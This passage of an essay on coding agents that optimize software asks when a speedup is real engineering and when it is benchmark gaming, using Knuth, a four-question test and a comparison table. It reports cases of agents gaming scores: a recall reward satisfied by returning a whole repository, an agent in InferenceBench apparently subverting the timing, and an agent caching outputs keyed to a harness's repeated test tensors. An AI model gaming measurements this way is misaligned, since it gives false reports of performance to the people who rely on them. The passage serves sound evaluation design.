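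Limits on what an agent can do may make a proxy hard to exploit, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against treating every rising score as evidence of gaming. It also gives a much clearer example of gaming than a scanf edit. For one day, a scorer based its reward on recall, the share of relevant items that an agent finds, so an agent could get a perfect score by returning the entire repository. That answer is useless to the person who asked, whereas a program with faster input still runs faster for its user.

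### Knuth on small efficiencies

Constant-factor work was ordinary engineering long before language models. The computer scientist Donald Knuth (1974) was defending small optimizations when he wrote that "premature optimization is the root of all evil", a line programmers often use to dismiss such work. *Revisiting Knuth’s “Premature Optimization” Paper* (Skarupke, 2025) shows this by returning to the original passage.

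Knuth's example is a program that keeps a list of distinct items and a count for each. To add an item, it scans the list for a match. The simplest loop checks on each pass for both a match and the end of the list. A second version first places the new item at the end, so the scan always finds a match and the loop no longer needs to check for the end. Knuth calculated that this version would be 21% faster for a list of 20 items. A third version unrolls the loop to compare two items per pass, for a further gain of about 12%.

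All three versions scan the list, so both gains are constant factors. Knuth wrote that other engineering disciplines never consider an easily obtained 12% improvement marginal, and that software engineers should take the same view, though he would not bother with it in a program meant to run once. His famous warning against premature optimization applies to the 97% of cases where small efficiencies don't matter. He added that programmers should not pass up their opportunities in the critical 3%.

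Knuth's condition is that programmers measure first, because they often guess wrongly about which code is critical. By Amdahl's law, making a loop 1.12× faster speeds up the whole program by 1.09× if the loop takes 80% of the running time, but by only 1.005× if it takes 5%. The models in the PIE study couldn't measure first because they received a program's text and no timings, but an agent that can run a profiler can.

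According to the reading notes *Premature optimisation* (2019), Knuth's observation that about 3% of the source text accounts for most of the running time applies to programs that are not limited by input and output. Many short competition programs are limited by input and output, so their critical code may be the lines that read the input. Replacing cin there can be the right choice by Knuth's standard.

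A model that unrolls a loop is also applying a technique that engineers have published and taught for decades. In *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN*, Dongarra and Hinds (1979) presented loop unrolling as a way to speed up short loops without writing assembly code, and compared its benefits on various computers and compilers.

Skarupke timed Knuth's versions of the search loop on modern hardware. On the longest lists he tried, dropping the check for the end sped up the search by 13.5%, and unrolling the loop added another 7%. On short lists he found no clear difference, and the median timings slightly favoured the simplest loop. C++'s standard search function, which already unrolls its loop by four, did best on average among the scanning methods. A fast hash table, which makes the scan unnecessary, did very well from about eight insertions.

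The hash table is the algorithmic improvement, and it was available in a library. Knuth's defence therefore shows that a small gain can be worth having, but not that a programmer or a model should settle for it.

### What the running time leaves out

Steve (2009), in *Knuth on go to*, quotes Knuth as saying that people tend to set up an easily understood quantitative goal instead of working directly for a qualitative one, such as good program structure. Knuth's example was the campaign to remove all jumps from programs. Speedup is also an easily understood quantitative goal, and it doesn't measure several things that matter to a program's owner.

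One concern is that settings an agent has tuned for one computer may need tuning again on the next, where the harness used to score them will not be available to detect the problem. Liu and colleagues found that a single GROMACS program, with its source unchanged, ran at 0.29× to 2.12× its baseline speed depending on build and runtime settings.

These tricks can also make code harder to read. Knuth's unrolled search jumps into the middle of a loop, and anyone who changes the program later has to work out why. *Premature optimisation* points out a less visible problem with the version that places the sought item at the end. It changes the list during a search, so two threads can't safely search the same list at once without extra locking. A test that runs one search at a time would show only the speedup.

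Changes to numerical results can be harmless or serious, depending on how the results will be used. Liu and colleagues set a numerical tolerance for each task, so the specification states how large a change is acceptable. Without a stated tolerance, a model has to guess how many digits the user needs.

A cache uses memory and needs a way to detect when its contents are out of date. If a function's results take 8 kilobytes each and the program calls it with a million different inputs, a cache that never discards anything grows to 8 gigabytes. In a short benchmark that repeats ten inputs, the same cache would take up 80 kilobytes and produce a large speedup.

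These drawbacks count against an edit, but they don't make it gaming. A programmer may accept them knowingly, and better algorithms have similar ones. A hash table generally takes more memory than a plain list, and a new numerical method usually rounds differently from the old one. So the drawbacks are a reason to examine each edit, whether its gain is algorithmic or constant-factor.

### Four questions for each edit

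Since the label "gaming" depends on the designer's intention, it helps to ask more specific questions about an edit:

- Does the gain survive new inputs and machines?
- Does the program still behave the same on all allowed inputs?
- Would the person who asked for the speedup accept the edit if told exactly what it does?
- Does the claim made for the edit match what was done?

A transfer test like the one described earlier shows whether a speedup holds on new inputs and machines. SPEC similarly requires that a compiler optimization help more than one benchmark program.

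Tests can only partly show whether optimized code behaves like the original. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* instead requires a proof, written in Lean, that the new function equals the old one. Lean's checker verifies the proof, and the researchers measure the speedup separately. Where only tests are available, they should cover the whole program. Liu and colleagues deliberately built invalid versions of two tasks to try out their checks. Four versions of one routine passed that routine's tests but failed the checks on the complete application.

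Preserved behaviour doesn't guarantee a real speedup. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents try to speed up a language model server. One submission, by an agent using GPT-5.3 Codex, had a reported speed of 118 million tokens (pieces of text) per second and 6.4 nanoseconds per token, about 20 clock cycles on a 3-gigahertz processor. The server still answered 122 of 500 test questions correctly, just above the 121.6 it needed. According to *InferenceBench*, the run's records indicate that the agent subverted the timing rather than making the model faster.

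A practical alternative to guessing at intentions is to ask whether the requester would accept the edit. The requester needs a full description of the edit, including its drawbacks, because "optimized memory use" could mean a better layout or an array too small for next month's data. During training there is nobody to ask about each edit, but designers can review a sample and write their decisions into the instructions or the harness.

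The table applies the four questions to seven cases.

| Edit | Does the gain survive? | Same behaviour on allowed inputs? | Would the requester accept it? | Accurate claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scanf for cin | Yes, where reading takes much of the time | Yes, if the format strings are right | Usually | Reads input faster |
| -O3 for the rewrite only | No, once the baseline gets it too | Yes, for a correct program | Yes, as a build setting | The flag made the program faster |
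| -march=native | On similar processors | Nearly, but it may crash on older machines | Yes for one's own servers, no for software sent to customers | Faster on this type of processor |
| -ffast-math | Often | No, results can change | Only if the changes are tolerable | Faster, with altered arithmetic |
| Shrunken array | Only on inputs that fit | Only if the new size covers the stated limit | Only with such a limit | Faster for inputs up to the new size |
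| Cache keyed to test inputs | No | Only if the key identifies the input fully | No | Faster on repeated calls with the same input |
| Specialization to a fixed production workload | On that workload | Yes, if other inputs take a general route | Yes, if the workload is stable | Faster on this workload |

Replacing cin with scanf is the easiest of the seven to defend. The main risk is a careless conversion, such as using the format string for ordinary integers to read a larger integer type. If the rewrite is correct, the only remaining dispute is what the speedup shows about the model.

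Adding the -O3 flag is a sound edit, and a user who had never switched on optimization would be glad to learn about it, but the speedup should not be measured against code compiled without the flag.

Whether the two numerical cases are legitimate depends on who will use the program. With -march=native, GCC may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice, so the last digits can differ between machines, though this seldom matters. With -ffast-math, a program that marks missing sensor readings as "not a number" may stop recognizing them. A game developer might accept that, but a hospital that averages patients' readings could not.

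The shrunken array is acceptable only if the model knew a limit on the input, which the prompt in the PIE study didn't give.

### Caches and special cases

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 to write GPU routines for language models. In early runs of one routine, the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000× because the routine was returning cached outputs. The harness passed it the same tensors (arrays of numbers) on every repetition, and the agent's code stored each output under the identity of its input tensor and reused it from the second repetition on.

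The cached answers passed the correctness checks, but they could be wrong in real use if a program wrote new numbers into the same tensor, as could the stored results in CUDA-L1. Luo and colleagues describe the cache as benchmark exploitation. The contest harness they used copies the tensors, which prevents such a key from matching.

A cache is legitimate when repeated inputs are part of the real workload, as with a web server that receives the same request thousands of times. The cache's developer would need to show that inputs repeat in practice, and to report times for first and repeated calls separately, because an average over both depends on how many repetitions the tester chose.

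The same study includes a sound edit that looks suspicious because it skips work. Another routine scores every token in a text and returns the 2,048 with the highest scores. If the text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the routine returns all of them whatever their scores, so the agents' version skips the scoring. The output is the same on every input, so a requester who understood the change would have no reason to object.

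Specialization to a production workload lies between these cases. Suppose 90% of the records in a nightly job share one format. An edit processes those records ten times faster but adds a format check that takes 1% of the original running time. The job then takes 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.20 of its former time, a 5× speedup. If the format's share falls to 10%, the speedup falls to 1.09×, and if the format disappears, the job runs 1% slower than before the edit. The output is correct in every case because the original code still processes all other records.

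Nothing in this edit is deceptive, but Cui and colleagues point out that a valid specialization on one workload can be a shortcut on another. The edit relies on a fact about the job if the 90% came from the company's own records, but if it came from a file generated by a benchmark's author, the edit is fitted to the test and a new file could remove the gain.

### Honest edits and misleading headlines

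The first three questions are about the edit, and the last is about the claims people make about it. If a model makes a hundred correct, useful edits to input routines and a researcher reports the average speedup as evidence that models discover better algorithms, the model hasn't gamed anything. The measurements are correct, but they don't support the researcher's conclusion.

In their abstract, Shypula and colleagues report a 6.86× speedup from adapting models to high-level optimization, and in their conclusion they write that the work improves algorithmic efficiency. They classified about a third of the edits they inspected as algorithmic. That breakdown and the warning about arrays are in an appendix, so someone who read only the abstract could easily take the whole 6.86× for algorithmic progress.

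A single edit can also be mislabelled. Calling the bit-counting improvement described earlier asymptotic wouldn't make the program worse, but it would mislead readers into expecting the speedup to keep growing with input size.

Luo and colleagues report accurate speedups that differ widely depending on the baseline. Their final version of the routine with the early caching problem was 92.68× faster than a PyTorch reference version. FlashInfer, a library of fast GPU routines, was already 47.08× faster than the same reference, so the new version was about 2× faster than FlashInfer. In a contest's official evaluation, the speedup over FlashInfer was 1.71×. The study includes all of these figures, and an engineer who already uses FlashInfer can expect a speedup of about 1.71×.

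An average can hide differences between workloads in the same way. The routine that selects 2,048 tokens has a reported average speedup of 1,101× over PyTorch. In 69 of the 128 test workloads, no text exceeds 2,048 tokens, so the routine can skip the scoring, and speedups range from 477× to 5,366×. On the other 59 workloads, speedups range from 107× to 756×. Someone who only processes long texts should therefore expect a smaller speedup than the average, although the edit is sound and the average is correct.

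Cui and colleagues treat each speedup as a claim about one workload, one machine and one set of compiler and runtime versions. A statement such as "2.2× faster than the original at -O3 on 10 MB files, from faster input parsing" gives a user enough information to repeat the test and doesn't suggest a new algorithm.

*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, by both coding agents and people. Both groups commonly included some form of validation, but quantitative measurements and discussions of trade-offs were sparse. Maintainers therefore often have no number to check a claimed speedup against, and may not learn its drawbacks. The paper argues that matching current human practice is too low a goal for agents, which could measure carefully as a routine part of every optimization.
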